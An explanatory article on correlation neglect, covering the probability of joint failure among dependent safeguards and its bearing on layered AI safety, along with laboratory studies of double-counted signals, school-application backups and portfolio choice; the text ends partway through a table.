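# Correlation neglect in probability judgment and overconfidence in layered AI safety

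## What does it mean to treat related risks as independent?

Correlation neglect is the error of treating signals or outcomes that depend on each other as if they were independent. Someone who reads the same story in two newspapers may feel much surer of it than after reading one, although both papers took it from a single news agency. A homeowner with two pumps in the cellar may think it will flood only if each pump fails separately, although a single power cut would stop both. Economists and psychologists have studied the error in experiments, and engineers know it from machines whose backups failed along with the main parts.

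Treating related risks as independent matters for AI safety because developers protect AI systems with several safeguards at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses. The protection depends on how often all the safeguards miss the same thing, and a person who estimates that by multiplying their separate failure rates can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The arithmetic of this error is better established than the claim that AI researchers and policymakers make it, which is largely inferred from laboratory studies of how people handle related probabilities in artificial tasks.

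### Joint failure and the chain rule

Layered safety, also called defence in depth, means using several safeguards so that harm requires all of them to fail. Joint failure means that every safeguard fails in the same case. A case is anything the safeguards must handle, such as a flood or a malicious request. If A, B and C are the events that the first, second and third of three safeguards fail, the probability of joint failure is P(A and B and C).

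To work it out one needs conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. P(B given A) is the share of the cases defeating the first safeguard that also defeat the second. The chain rule builds the joint probability out of such terms:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The chain rule holds for any three events, whether or not they are independent. Two events are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. If the three failures are independent, P(B given A) equals P(B), P(C given A and B) equals P(C), and the chain rule reduces to the product of the separate failure rates. Three independent safeguards that each fail in 10% of cases would then all fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1% of cases.

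*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of backups in aviation, gives the example of a part that fails with probability 0.0001 over some period. If an engineer treats two such parts as independent, the chance of losing both is 0.0001 squared, or 0.00000001. This shortcut is attractive because it yields a ten-thousandfold improvement without any new tests. Testing could hardly have shown that improvement, because failures that rare almost never turn up in a laboratory.

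Writers on AI multiply failure probabilities in the same way. According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), a stack of techniques that each fail with probability 0.1 can reach a joint failure probability of one in ten billion if the failures are independent. This takes ten techniques. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) imagine a chatbot whose three layers of defence miss 40%, 30% and 50% of one kind of attack, so 6% get through. Both works state that they assume independence, but their results can mislead when people repeat them without that assumption.

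### Three safeguards and a few hard cases

Now suppose that 5% of cases are hard. Each safeguard fails in 90% of the hard cases and about 5.8% of the others, and within each kind of case the failures are independent. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, since 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.058 is about 0.1. Testing the safeguards one at a time would therefore give the same three failure rates as before.

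The table follows 100,000 cases through the stack.

| Kind of case | Number | Defeat the first safeguard | Defeat the first two | Defeat all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,050 | 3,645 |
| Other | 95,000 | 5,500 | 318 | 18 |
| All | 100,000 | 10,000 | 4,368 | 3,663 |
| All, if failures were independent | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |

Joint failure happens in about 3.7% of cases, some 37 times the 0.1% calculated by assuming independence. The chain rule shows where the extra failures come from. P(A) is still 10%, but P(B given A) is 43.7% and P(C given A and B) is 83.9%. These probabilities rise because hard cases make up 5% of what reaches the first safeguard, 45% of what gets past it, and 93% of what gets past the second.

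For the same reason, adding layers helps less than one would expect. If safeguards failed independently, each added one with a 10% failure rate would cut joint failure to a tenth of what it was. Here, a fourth safeguard of the same kind would cut it only from 3.7% to about 3.3%. Making the existing three better at hard cases would help far more. If each failed in half of the hard cases, joint failure would drop to about 0.6%, although each one's overall failure rate would only fall from 10% to 8%.

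The example is a small instance of a general result about software. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that programs written by separate teams should be expected to fail together, and Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain their model. Call the difficulty of a case the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on it. For two programs that fail independently on any given case,

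P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

Assuming independence gives the squared average as the probability of joint failure. In this model, the true probability also includes the variance in failure probability across cases, which is never negative, so the assumption understates joint failure unless all cases are equally difficult. In a toy example from Littlewood and colleagues, a single program fails with probability 0.0058 and both programs in a pair fail with probability 0.0037. Squaring the single rate would give 0.0000336, which is too low by a factor of about 110. Adding the second program removes roughly a third of the failures, rather than the 99.4% expected under independence.

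Their discussion also distinguishes two meanings of "independent". People often use the word for things with separate origins, such as two teams that never spoke or two products from rival firms. Statistical independence means that one thing failing does not change the probability that the other fails, and separate origins do not guarantee this.

Several safeguards can fail together because of a single condition, called a common cause. In June 1982, as Downer recounts, a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean because it had flown into volcanic ash. Even a rare common cause can make joint failure much more likely than it would be if the safeguards were independent. If three independent safeguards each fail in 10% of cases, all three fail together in 0.1% of cases. If a common cause disables all three in 1% of cases, and they fail independently the rest of the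 time so that each still fails in 10% overall, they fail together in about 1.1% of cases. That is eleven times the independent figure, and nearly all of it comes from the common cause.

### How much can dependence change the answer?

For two events, one number is enough to describe how strongly they depend on each other. This is the correlation coefficient r, which is 0 under independence and positive when the events tend to occur together. Writing a for P(A) and b for P(B), the formula is

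P(A and B) = ab + r × √(a(1 − a) × b(1 − b))

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time, the probability that both fail is 0.01 + 0.09r, where r is the correlation between their failures. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles that probability, from 1% to 1.9%. In the hard-cases example, r is about 0.37, which sounds moderate, but the two safeguards fail together in 4.4% of cases.

In this formula, r cannot take every value between −1 and 1, as Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) point out in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories. For events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22, setting r to −1 gives an impossible joint probability of −0.124; the lowest possible r is −0.339. For two safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, r can range from about −0.11 to 1.

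Correlations between pairs also don't determine how often three safeguards fail together. Suppose each safeguard fails in 10% of cases and each pair is independent, so any two fail together in 1% of cases. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.1%, but all three could fail together in anywhere from 0% to 1% of cases. Someone who checked every pair and found no correlation could therefore underestimate the risk of all three failing by a factor of ten.

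If nothing is known about how the failures depend on each other, the probability that all the safeguards fail is at most the smallest of their separate failure probabilities, since joint failure requires the least likely failure to happen. It is at least the sum of the separate probabilities minus (n − 1), where n is the number of safeguards, or zero if that result is negative. These limits are called the Fréchet bounds, and no narrower range is valid without further information. For the three safeguards, the probabilities sum to 0.3, and 0.3 − 2 is negative, so the probability of joint failure is between 0 and 10%.

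A range from 0 to 10% is wide, and at its upper end the second and third safeguards add nothing. Ferson and colleagues note that an analyst may be confident about the sign of the dependence without knowing its size, for instance because two components share a manufacturer and a repair history. If the safeguards can only be positively dependent, the lower bound rises to the product of their individual failure probabilities, and the probability of joint failure lies between 0.1% and 10%. The estimate that assumes independence is then the most optimistic one the evidence allows, which makes it a strange best guess.

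### Two forms of the error

People can neglect correlation between things they are told or between things they expect to happen. *Correlation Concern* (2021), a theoretical paper on choice, covers both cases. It describes the usual model of the error, in which agents treat any two "actions or signals" of unknown correlation as independent.

Treating signals from a shared source as independent counts the same evidence twice. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) cites Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. Suppose he thinks the story is as likely true as false, and that the paper is four times as likely to print it if it is true as if it is false. One copy should raise his confidence from 50% to 80%. If he treats the second copy as new evidence, his confidence will rise to 94%, even though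 that copy told him nothing new. Real sources seldom overlap so completely, but partial overlap causes a smaller error of the same kind. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who combines her own reading of a problem with an AI system's and treats agreement between the two as independent corroboration, even when both rest on the same information.

Treating related outcomes as independent means misjudging how likely they are to fail or succeed together. *A Theory of Choice Bracketing under Risk* (2021) formally models this mistake for someone facing two gambles at once. The person knows the odds of each gamble but weights every pair of results by the product of their separate probabilities instead of their true joint probability. School applications are an everyday example. If all schools rank applicants by the same exam, a rejection from one makes rejection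 from the others more likely. Rees-Jones, Shorrer and Tergiman (2020), in *Correlation Neglect in Student-to-School Matching*, found that people left out safe choices in this situation.

A person could make either mistake without the other, so evidence of double counting does not by itself show that people misjudge joint failure. The arithmetic is closely related, though, because three approvals are strong evidence only to the extent that joint failure is rare. For example, the three safeguards could be inspectors who never raise a false alarm but each miss 10% of dangerous items, with 1% of all items being dangerous. If all three pass an item and their misses are independent, the chance that the item is dangerous is about 1 in 99,000. With the hard cases from the example above, it is about 1 in 2,700.

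### Which way the error runs

If you multiply the probabilities of positively dependent events as though they were independent, you underestimate the chance that they all happen. That makes you too optimistic if the events are failures and too pessimistic if they are successes.

Engineers distinguish two basic arrangements, parallel and series. TU Delft's *System Reliability*, a textbook chapter for civil engineers, illustrates them with flood defences. A second ring of dikes inside the first makes a parallel system, because the land floods only if both rings fail. The segments of a single ring form a series system, because every segment must hold. In *STK3405*, lecture slides for a University of Oslo course, Huseby and Dahl prove that wrongly assuming independence overstates the reliability of a parallel system and understates that of a series system when the components have a strong form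 of positive dependence called association.

The three safeguards show both effects. As a parallel system, they fail in 3.7% of cases, while multiplying their failure rates gives 0.1%. If they are instead three steps of a plan, each of which must succeed, multiplying the success rates gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 72.9%. The true figure is 79.4%, because the failures tend to occur in the same cases, leaving more cases with no failures. The gap is fairly small because each step is likely to succeed. If each step had only a 10% chance of success, with the same pattern of dependence, multiplying would give the plan a 0.1% chance when the true chance was 3.7%.

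Dependence can also be negative, and then both errors reverse. Ferson and colleagues describe a pair of backups in which the same one always starts first for a given kind of trigger. That unit wears out while the other stays in good condition, so the two may be less likely to fail together than if they were independent. Designers can aim for a similar effect by choosing safeguards with different weaknesses, so that one can easily handle cases that are difficult for another.

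Many real systems are neither purely parallel nor purely series, and Huseby and Dahl conclude that the error in these systems can go in either direction. If protection requires at least two of the three safeguards to work, the independent estimate of system failure is 2.8% and the true figure, with the hard cases, is 5.8%, so the system looks safer than it is. If failure and success are swapped throughout, so that each safeguard fails 90% of the time, the independent estimate is 97.2% and the true figure is 94.2%, so the system looks slightly less safe than it is.

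## What happens when people combine signals that share a source?

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2013) tested a laboratory version of the two newspapers that share a news agency. They could calculate the best possible answer and measure how far people's answers differed from it. They later added variations to test why people go wrong, and *The Review of Economic Studies* published the revised study in 2019.

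Participants estimated the number of objects in an imaginary container, such as peas in a vase. Their only information came from four computers, A to D, each of which drew an estimate at random from the same bell curve, centred on the true number. The estimates were right on average, but any one could be well off because the curve's standard deviation was half the true number.

The four computers' errors were independent, which is the kind of independence that matters when combining signals. Two good thermometers in one room will show similar readings because they measure the same temperature, but they are still two pieces of evidence as long as their errors are independent.

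Every participant saw computer A's estimate directly, along with three messages from intermediaries, which were also computer programs. In the control group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. In the correlated group, the first intermediary sent the average of A and B, the second the average of A and C, and the third the average of A and D. Participants in this group could use A's estimate to work out the other three, so both groups had the same information and should have given the same answers.

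To make sure participants understood this, the experimenters gave them a diagram of who passed what to whom and required them to answer control questions before starting. In one question from Enke and Zimmermann's instructions, computers A, B and C estimate 6, 12 and 16, and participants must work out that the second intermediary will report 11. Anyone who later double-counted A's estimate had therefore already shown that they knew how the messages were produced.

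After ten rounds, the experimenters drew one at random and paid up to €10 for the accuracy of that round's estimate. An estimate that was 10% off earned €8.40, one that was 20% off earned €3.60, and one that was 25% off or worse earned nothing.

### One trial, worked through

In one round, the four computers estimated 12, 9, 10 and 0. The control group saw these numbers, while the correlated group saw 12 from computer A and 10.5, 11 and 6 from the intermediaries.

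To undo the averaging, a participant doubles each message and subtracts 12. This gives 9, 10 and 0 again, and the best estimate is the plain average of the four computers:

(12 + 9 + 10 + 0) / 4 = 7.75

A participant who treats the four numbers on the screen as independent averages those instead:

(12 + 10.5 + 11 + 6) / 4 = 9.88

The second answer is too high because it counts A's estimate, the highest of the four, once directly and three more times as half of a message. This gives A's estimate 62.5% of the weight and those of B, C and D 12.5% each. When A's estimate is lower than the others, the same mistake makes the answer too low.

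Few people give exactly one answer or the other, so Enke and Zimmermann placed every estimate on a scale between them. They call the result the naivety parameter, χ:

χ = (stated estimate − correct estimate) / (full-neglect estimate − correct estimate)

A χ of 0 means someone fully corrected for the overlap, and a χ of 1 means they ignored it. The correlated group's median estimate in this round was 9.2, which gives a χ of (9.2 − 7.75) / (9.88 − 7.75), or 0.68. Values below 0 or above 1 also occur, usually because someone miscalculated.

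"Correct" here means the best estimate that the signals allow, and a worse estimate can still be closer to the truth by chance. The container in this round held 10 objects. If the experimenters had drawn this round for payment, a participant who gave the correct estimate of 7.75 would have earned €1.90, while one who ignored the overlap would have earned €9.98. In four of the ten rounds, the full-neglect answer was closer to the truth than the correct estimate.

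Over many rounds, though, double counting wastes information. Averaging the estimates of four independent computers halves the typical error of a single one. With the lopsided weights of full neglect, the typical error is about 66% of a single computer's, so the result is only as accurate as an equal average of about 2.3 independent computers. In a simple model with two signals, Enke and Zimmermann show that people who neglect the overlap will also believe their estimate is more precise than it is. The experiment did not test this prediction, because it asked people for estimates but not how sure they were.

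### How strong was the neglect?

For each participant, Enke and Zimmermann took the median χ over the ten rounds. The median of these values was 0.68 in the correlated group and 0.05 in the control group, with 47 people in each. The control group's answers show that people had no trouble averaging four numbers. Including the fixed payments, the correlated group earned €10.25 on average and the control group earned €12.92.

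The experimenters tripled the top payment to €30 for two further groups to test whether people had skipped the extra arithmetic because €10 was too little. Median χ was practically the same as before, at 0.65 with correlated signals and 0.02 with independent ones. In the 2013 data, people with more at stake took about 19 seconds longer over a typical answer, so they did try harder, but this did not make their answers more accurate.

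Enke and Zimmermann also found that participants did not improve with practice, as χ showed no downward trend across the rounds with correlated signals. But participants were not told the true number after each round, so they had little to learn from, which weakens the evidence that practice does not help.

People differed widely. When the economists fitted a statistical model that sorts participants into two types, about 17% were nearly perfect, with a χ of 0.06. The other 83% had a χ of 0.79, and their answers were much more scattered. The median of 0.68 therefore reflects a mix of these types more than a typical person who corrects for a third of the overlap. People with better school grades tended to show less neglect, as did people with higher scores on a pattern-matching intelligence test. Each additional puzzle solved, out of ten, was associated with a χ about 0.09 lower. Together,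 grades and test scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation between people.

The size of the effect also depends on details of the design. In another version, with 96 participants, Enke and Zimmermann changed several things at once. They told people how the computer had drawn the true number, routed all four signals through intermediaries, dropped the story about the container and used a different payment rule. Median χ was 0.39 with correlated signals and 0 with independent ones. Participants still neglected the correlation, but the effect was little more than half the earlier 0.68.

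### Trading on double-counted information

Economists often argue that markets eliminate individual mistakes, because people who reason well profit at the expense of those who don't. Enke and Zimmermann tested this with 288 further participants in 36 groups of four buyers and four sellers. In each round, the group traded an asset whose value was the true number from the estimation task. Every trader received the same four numbers as participants in the original experiment and had five minutes to think before trading began. The numbers were correlated in half of the groups and independent in the other half.

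When signals were correlated, prices moved in the direction of neglect in nine of the ten rounds. They centred on roughly 0.6 on the χ scale, while prices with independent signals stayed fairly close to the correct value. In one round, the correct estimate was 38,910.5 and full neglect would have given 25,625. The median price in that round was 35,000 with correlated signals and 41,000 with independent ones. Prices were more distorted in groups whose traders neglected the correlation more, and the traders with the highest χ earned the least.

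Unlike the participants who worked alone, traders learned the asset's true value and their own profit after every round, and they could watch others bid. Even so, neither their estimates nor their prices improved over ten rounds. One likely reason is that a single true value is weak evidence about which way of estimating is correct. In the four rounds where the true value happened to favour the full-neglect answer, the feedback made the mistake look correct.

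The market's rules are another possible explanation. Nearly half of the traders, 3.8 out of eight on average, had a χ close to zero, so every group had some good examples. But each person could only buy or only sell, and sellers had just four assets each. The careful traders also held back when the asset was too cheap, ending up with only 7.7 of their group's 16 assets on average, perhaps because they did not want to risk everything on an uncertain value. A market with professional traders who can buy and sell without such limits might correct prices better. In this market, though, putting people who saw the problem together with people who did not was not enough to fix it.

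### Noticing the overlap or calculating it away

To get from 10.5 back to 9, a person must first notice that the messages overlap, then realise that the original estimates are what matter, and finally do the arithmetic. The 2013 working paper attributed the error to a lack of ability, since higher pay did not reduce it and people with higher test scores did better. The variations that Enke and Zimmermann added afterwards mostly suggest that the difficulty lies in the earlier steps.

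| Version | What participants faced | Participants | Median χ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Four computers, with A's estimate averaged into three messages | 47 | 0.68 |
| High stakes | The same, for up to €30 | 47 | 0.65 |
| Low complexity | Fewer computers | 47 | 0.00 |
| Many stimuli | A different number of computers and a different rule for the intermediaries | 47 | 0.25 |
| Alternating | Rounds with correlated signals mixed with rounds with independent ones | 47 | 0.02 |
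| Intermediaries | A hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 46 | 0.09 |
| Math | An instruction to average the four computers' original estimates | 47 | 0.00 |
| Multiply | No overlap, but messages inflated by a known factor | 46 | 0.00 |

With fewer computers, the typical participant no longer neglected the correlation. This fits either explanation, because in a smaller problem the double counting is easier to notice and the answer is easier to calculate. The Many stimuli treatment helps separate the two explanations. In Enke and Zimmermann's model of attention, more messages make people less likely to notice double counting, even if the arithmetic is no harder. Median χ rose from 0 to 0.25, as the model predicts, but stayed well below the baseline, so the number of messages probably explains only part of the neglect.

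The Multiply condition tested the arithmetic more directly. The intermediaries each received one of the signals from B, C and D and multiplied it by 1.5 before passing it on, so participants had to undo three distortions, as in the baseline. They did so almost perfectly. In the trial with signals of 12, 9, 10 and 0, averaging the messages uncorrected would have given 10.13. The median answer was 8.3, fairly close to the correct 7.75. In the baseline, the same trial required doubling three numbers and subtracting 12 from each, which people could presumably also do.

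In a variation called Face value, three more machines added a known number to the intermediaries' messages after the intermediaries had averaged in A's estimate. In the same trial this number was −6, so the screen showed 12, 4.5, 5 and 0. A participant who took everything at face value would have answered 5.38, one who removed only the −6 would have answered 9.88, and one who removed both distortions would have answered 7.75. The median answer was 9. Most of the 45 participants evidently corrected the distortion that the machines added and then treated the messages as independent. They did think critically about the messages, but they either missed the overlap or did not think it needed correcting.

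If noticing is the obstacle, a hint should help even if it contains no method. The Intermediaries version tested this with a short paragraph that told people to "think carefully about what the intermediaries do" and what this implied for the messages. Participants already had the diagram and had passed the control questions, so the hint gave them no new information. Median χ fell from 0.68 to 0.09.

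In the Alternating version, participants received no hint. The instructions explained both ways the intermediaries could form their messages, and participants learned before each round which one applied. Median χ fell to 0.02, apparently because the contrast drew attention to the feature that people overlook when they see only one arrangement.

The Math treatment gave participants the most explicit instructions, telling them that the best strategy was to average the four computers' original estimates. They only had to do the calculation, and their median χ was 0. The instructions would have helped little if most participants had been unable to do the calculation.

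These remedies were less complete than the medians suggest. Enke and Zimmermann also compared average χ, which reflects the people who still went badly wrong. It was 0.62 with correlated signals at normal and high stakes, about 0.25 after the hint about the intermediaries, and about 0.33 after the explicit instruction. A minority kept neglecting the correlation, or tried to correct for it and failed, even when they knew what to aim for. Failure to notice the correlation explains most of the effect, and trouble with the calculation probably explains some of the rest.

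This reading would also explain the high-stakes result. Someone who has not noticed the overlap will spend extra effort checking the average of the wrong four numbers. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) moved away from their original verdict and stressed the complexity of the problem over a lack of computing skill. Enke's doctoral thesis, *On the Formation and Economic Implications of Subjective Beliefs and Individual Preferences* (2016), which includes the study, also concludes that many people struggle to identify double counting in the first place.

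A related error, neglecting signals one did not see, seems to have a similar cause. Enke (2020) found that many people who had to allow for such signals did not even think of them, and that the computational complexity of the problem affected how often this happened. Complexity may therefore cause errors by keeping people from considering something they could have handled if they had thought of it.

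Wishful thinking may contribute slightly to correlation neglect. The Stanford economists Bolte and Fan gave people signals about their own performance on an intelligence test. Their results suggest that people may neglect the correlation between signals when the news is good, to maintain a flattering belief. This difference between good and bad news disappeared when the question had nothing to do with the participant's self-image. They add that the effect was too small to make people update significantly more on good news about their own scores than on bad.

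### From imaginary containers to newspapers

Most participants were students at the University of Bonn, and people rarely face a task like this one, with numbers coming from a row of computers, outside a laboratory. The artificial task let the researchers fully control the signals, which they had to do to know the correct answer. How well the results apply to other people and problems is a separate question.

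In a more natural test, Enke and Zimmermann asked new participants to predict how much the German economy would grow in 2012, and paid them for accuracy. One group read a shortened newspaper article about a joint forecast of 0.9% by several research institutes. Another group also read an earlier article, in which one of these institutes, in Halle, predicted 1.3%. The article on the joint forecast listed the Halle institute as a contributor to that forecast, so the earlier prediction should have added no new information.

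The median prediction was 0.82% among those who read only about the joint forecast and 1.1% among those who read both articles. The 1.1% figure is exactly halfway between the two published forecasts, as if readers had given them equal weight.

Unlike the results with the computers, these results could have other explanations. Readers might have thought that the joint forecast gave too little weight to Halle, but only seven of the 56 people asked about this suspected it. Readers might also have assumed that the experimenters would not give them an irrelevant article. To rule this out, Enke and Zimmermann asked another 59 people a second question, about the labour market, which provided a reason for including the Halle article. These 59 people made almost the same growth predictions as the others who read both articles.

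One result from the newspaper study is hard to explain if people merely fail to notice the overlap. In a version reported in 2013, a summary at the end of the two articles repeated that the Halle institute had taken part in the joint forecast, yet the median prediction was still 1.1%. Apparently, people who know that two sources overlap do not always see that the overlap makes one of them redundant. The hint in the laboratory experiment prompted participants to work out what the overlap implied, whereas the summary only stated that it existed. This difference could explain why the hint worked and the summary did not, though the two studies were not designed to test it.

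Enke and Zimmermann suspect that neglect may vary even more in the general population than among their student participants, because abilities there are more diverse. The link between neglect and ability also suggests that a group selected for mathematical skill might do better. But the link was moderate, and the experiments did not include specialists judging a problem from their own field. Specialists often know where their information comes from and can spend more than five minutes on it, but they seldom get a diagram that shows exactly which sources overlap and by how much.

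### When agreement looks like evidence

The messages in the experiment agreed more closely than the estimates behind them did. In the trial above, the four computers' estimates ranged from 0 to 12, but the correlated group saw numbers ranging only from 6 to 12. Averaging in a shared estimate brings the messages closer together, so anyone who takes agreement as a sign of reliability will find them more convincing than the original estimates.

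In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman observed that people feel confident in a prediction when the information behind it is consistent. But information is often consistent because it is redundant, and several sources of a given quality predict better when they are independent than when they overlap. Redundancy can therefore raise confidence while lowering accuracy.

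How much overlap costs is easy to calculate for advisers who are equally good. If the errors of any two of them have correlation r, the average opinion of n advisers is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.25, four advisers are worth about 2.3 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.9. Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler drew attention to this ceiling in 1985. However many advisers one consults, they are never worth more than 1/r independent ones, which is four in this case. Someone who assumes independence would think that going from four advisers to a hundred cuts the typical error to a fifth, when it actually falls by less than a quarter. The formula applies equally to advice from several AI systems whose errors are correlated.

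In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil tested whether people consider where agreeing reports come from. Some participants read several reports that relied on different primary sources (a "true consensus"), while others read several reports that all relied on the same one (a "false consensus"). Across four experiments, participants were about equally confident in the conclusion either way, even right after they had said that a true consensus was more believable. They knew the principle but did not apply it, much like the students who could describe how the intermediaries worked but still averaged their messages.

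Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes later narrowed this finding in *Getting to the Source of the Illusion of Consensus* (2022). They suspected that participants had doubted whether the different primary sources were independent, which would make caution about a true consensus reasonable. They found the illusion again when the relationship between the primary sources was ambiguous. When they made clear that the sources rested on separate data, most people were more confident in the true consensus than in the false one.

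## Do people see when their backups will fail together?

People who neglect correlation between outcomes may choose a backup that is likely to fail when their first option does. Rees-Jones and colleagues studied this mistake in school applications, where the second school on a list serves as a backup for the first.

In their opening example, an applicant can apply to two of three schools, which are worth 3, 2 and 1 to her. All three use the same exam, which she has not yet taken, and her score is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99. The best school admits anyone who scores at least 50, the middle school admits anyone who scores at least 45, and the worst school admits everyone.

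The middle school is a poor backup even though it admits 55% of applicants. She needs it only if she scores below 50, and just five of those fifty scores are high enough to get in, so it helps in only 10% of the cases in which the best school rejects her. Applying to the best and middle schools is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 2, or 1.6 on average, while applying to the best and worst is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1, or 2.

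Someone who treats the two admissions as independent will put the chance of getting into the middle school after a rejection from the best one at 55% instead of 10%. Applying to that pair then seems to be worth 2.05, which makes it look like the better choice. They would also put the chance of two rejections at 0.5 × 0.45, or 22.5%, when it is really 45%.

### The same odds in two versions

To test whether people make this mistake, Rees-Jones and colleagues gave each problem a twin in which every school sets its own test. In the example's twin, the middle school requires a score of 90 on its own test, so it again admits 10% of the applicants whom the best school rejects. The "aggressive" list, with the best and middle schools, and the "diversified" list, with the best and worst schools, each have the same odds in both versions. A person who understands both versions should therefore choose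 the same list in each.

In early 2019, 165 students at Penn State University worked through nine such pairs. Places at the three schools were worth $10, $5 and $2.50, and each student was paid for one randomly chosen question. In the pair that matched the example, 48.5% of students chose the aggressive list when the schools shared a test, but 10.9% did when the tests were separate. Averaged over all nine pairs, the figures were 43.5% and 23.4%.

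In one pair, the best school required a score of 50 and the middle school required 55 on the same test, so the middle school would reject anyone the best school had rejected. Even so, 26.7% of students listed these two schools, giving up a guaranteed $2.50 if the best school rejected them. When the tests were separate and the middle school required an impossible score of 100, 7.9% listed both schools.

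### Taste for risk and other explanations

Some students might choose the aggressive list because they like risk. To check this, Rees-Jones and colleagues also offered the students the same gambles as lotteries with the probabilities written out. In the pair that matched the example, 92.7% preferred the lottery that corresponds to the diversified list. Many of the students who had chosen the aggressive list evidently did not want the risk once they could see it.

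Another possibility is that the separate-test version makes the middle school look bad. People can easily dismiss a school that is both worth less than the best one and harder to enter, even if they never think about correlation. In four of the nine pairs, however, the middle school was easier to enter than the best school in both versions. The shared test still raised the share of aggressive lists in those pairs by about 14 percentage points on average, compared with about 25 points in the other five. The middle school's unattractiveness may therefore explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it.

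The students also did three rounds of the estimation task with overlapping signals, which gave each student a naivety parameter χ. Those with a higher χ more often chose the aggressive list when the test was shared and the diversified list when the tests were separate. This suggests the two forms of correlation neglect have something in common. But the evidence is fairly weak, because 40% of students had a χ below 0 or above 1. Rees-Jones and colleagues excluded these values, which they had not planned to do, and the link was weaker when they included them.

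A later experiment, with 165 online participants in 2022, tested for the same mistake by drawing the admission thresholds at random, regardless of whether the schools shared a test. This time the odds differed between the two conditions, so people's choices should have differed too. Someone maximising their expected payment would have chosen the aggressive list 22 percentage points less often when the schools shared a test. The participants chose it only 3 points less often, although all of them had correctly answered a question about how the test scores worked.

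Rees-Jones and colleagues then asked which probabilities best explained these choices. For every list, they calculated the chance of ending up at each school in two ways, once for a shared test and once for separate tests. They assumed that a person facing a shared test acts on a mixture of the two:

perceived chance = χ × (chance if tests were separate) + (1 − χ) × (true chance)

The best-fitting χ was 1.0 (standard error 0.1), which means full neglect. Once the model included the probabilities for separate tests, the true probabilities added almost nothing to its predictions. The model describes the group as one typical person, so some individuals may still have taken the shared test into account.

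This analysis also makes a taste for risk an unlikely explanation. If participants had used the true probabilities throughout, their choices would imply that they valued the $5 school at 1.7 times the $2.50 school when the tests were separate, which is mildly cautious, and at 2.5 times when the test was shared, which is risk-seeking. Correlation neglect predicts this pattern, whereas there is no obvious reason why people's taste for risk would change with the number of tests.

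### Five ways of correcting the mistake

In December 2021, Rees-Jones and colleagues tried five corrections on 1,999 online participants, each of whom made a single paid choice. Two control groups received no help, and one faced separate tests while the other faced a shared test. The remaining five groups faced a shared test.

| Group | Help that participants received | Aggressive list | Diversified list |
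|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tests | None | 20.6% | 63.0% |
| Shared test | None | 37.2% | 38.7% |
| Lottery | The true odds of the list they had submitted, with a chance to change it | 37.6% | 47.3% |
| Score explanation | A worked example of which scores lead to which school | 35.6% | 40.6% |
| Sequential | A separate screen for choosing the second school | 35.2% | 46.9% |
| Extra practice | Questions about where students with given scores would end up | 33.6% | 48.0% |
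| UK advice | A warning modelled on the British admissions service | 28.0% | 52.8% |

Only the British-style warning clearly reduced the number of aggressive lists. It told participants that "your second choice should be used as a backup", and that they would attend that school only if their score was too low for the first and high enough for the second. The warning removed about 55% of the gap between the two control groups, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 95%. Showing people the odds and giving them extra practice increased the number of diversified lists, but mostly by drawing people away from other, stranger choices.

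In the practice group, 91% answered the extra questions correctly on the first attempt, so most understood how the admissions worked, but a third still chose the aggressive list. Rees-Jones and colleagues suspect that the British warning did better because it simply told people what to do. The warning may have improved their choices without improving their sense of how likely two rejections were, but the experiment did not ask them about that likelihood.

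The weak effect of showing the odds is harder to explain, because the Penn State students had overwhelmingly preferred the diversified lotteries. One difference is that those students compared both sets of odds side by side, while the online participants had already submitted a list and saw only its odds. 89% of them kept their original list. The researchers suggest that people were reluctant to spend time revising it or trusted their first intuition too much.

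### Backup choices in real admissions

Rees-Jones and colleagues point to similar choices by real applicants. In the United Kingdom, most students apply to university before they take their final exams, and they may hold one "firm" offer and one "insurance" offer. A review by the admissions service found that 42% of those who applied before their results chose an insurance offer with conditions at least as strict as their firm offer's, which makes the insurance worthless in nearly all such cases.

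In Kenya, Lucas and Mbiti found that 36% of the top 5% of students in 2004 listed a second-choice school that was more selective than their first. Doing so lowered their chance of entering a national school by over two percentage points, in a sample where only 7.2% of students got in.

These figures show that people choose useless backups even when their education is at stake, but they don't show why. The British review also found that applicants were confused about the rules and jargon. Without knowing how much students value each school, researchers can identify only the most obvious mistakes, so the experiments offered fixed sums of money instead.

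### Investments that rise and fall together

Investors face a similar problem when they buy a second asset to protect against losses on the first. The protection is weak if both tend to lose value at the same time. In *Correlation Neglect in Portfolio Choice*, Eyster and Weizsäcker (2016) gave 146 students in Berlin four pairs of investment problems. The two problems in each pair looked different but offered the same possible results. In one pair, students divided 60 points between assets E and F in one problem and between G and H in the other. Each problem had four equally likely outcomes, and the table shows the payment in euros for investing everything in one asset.

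| Asset | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| F | 12 | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| G | 12 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
| H | 12 | 18 | 18 | 24 |

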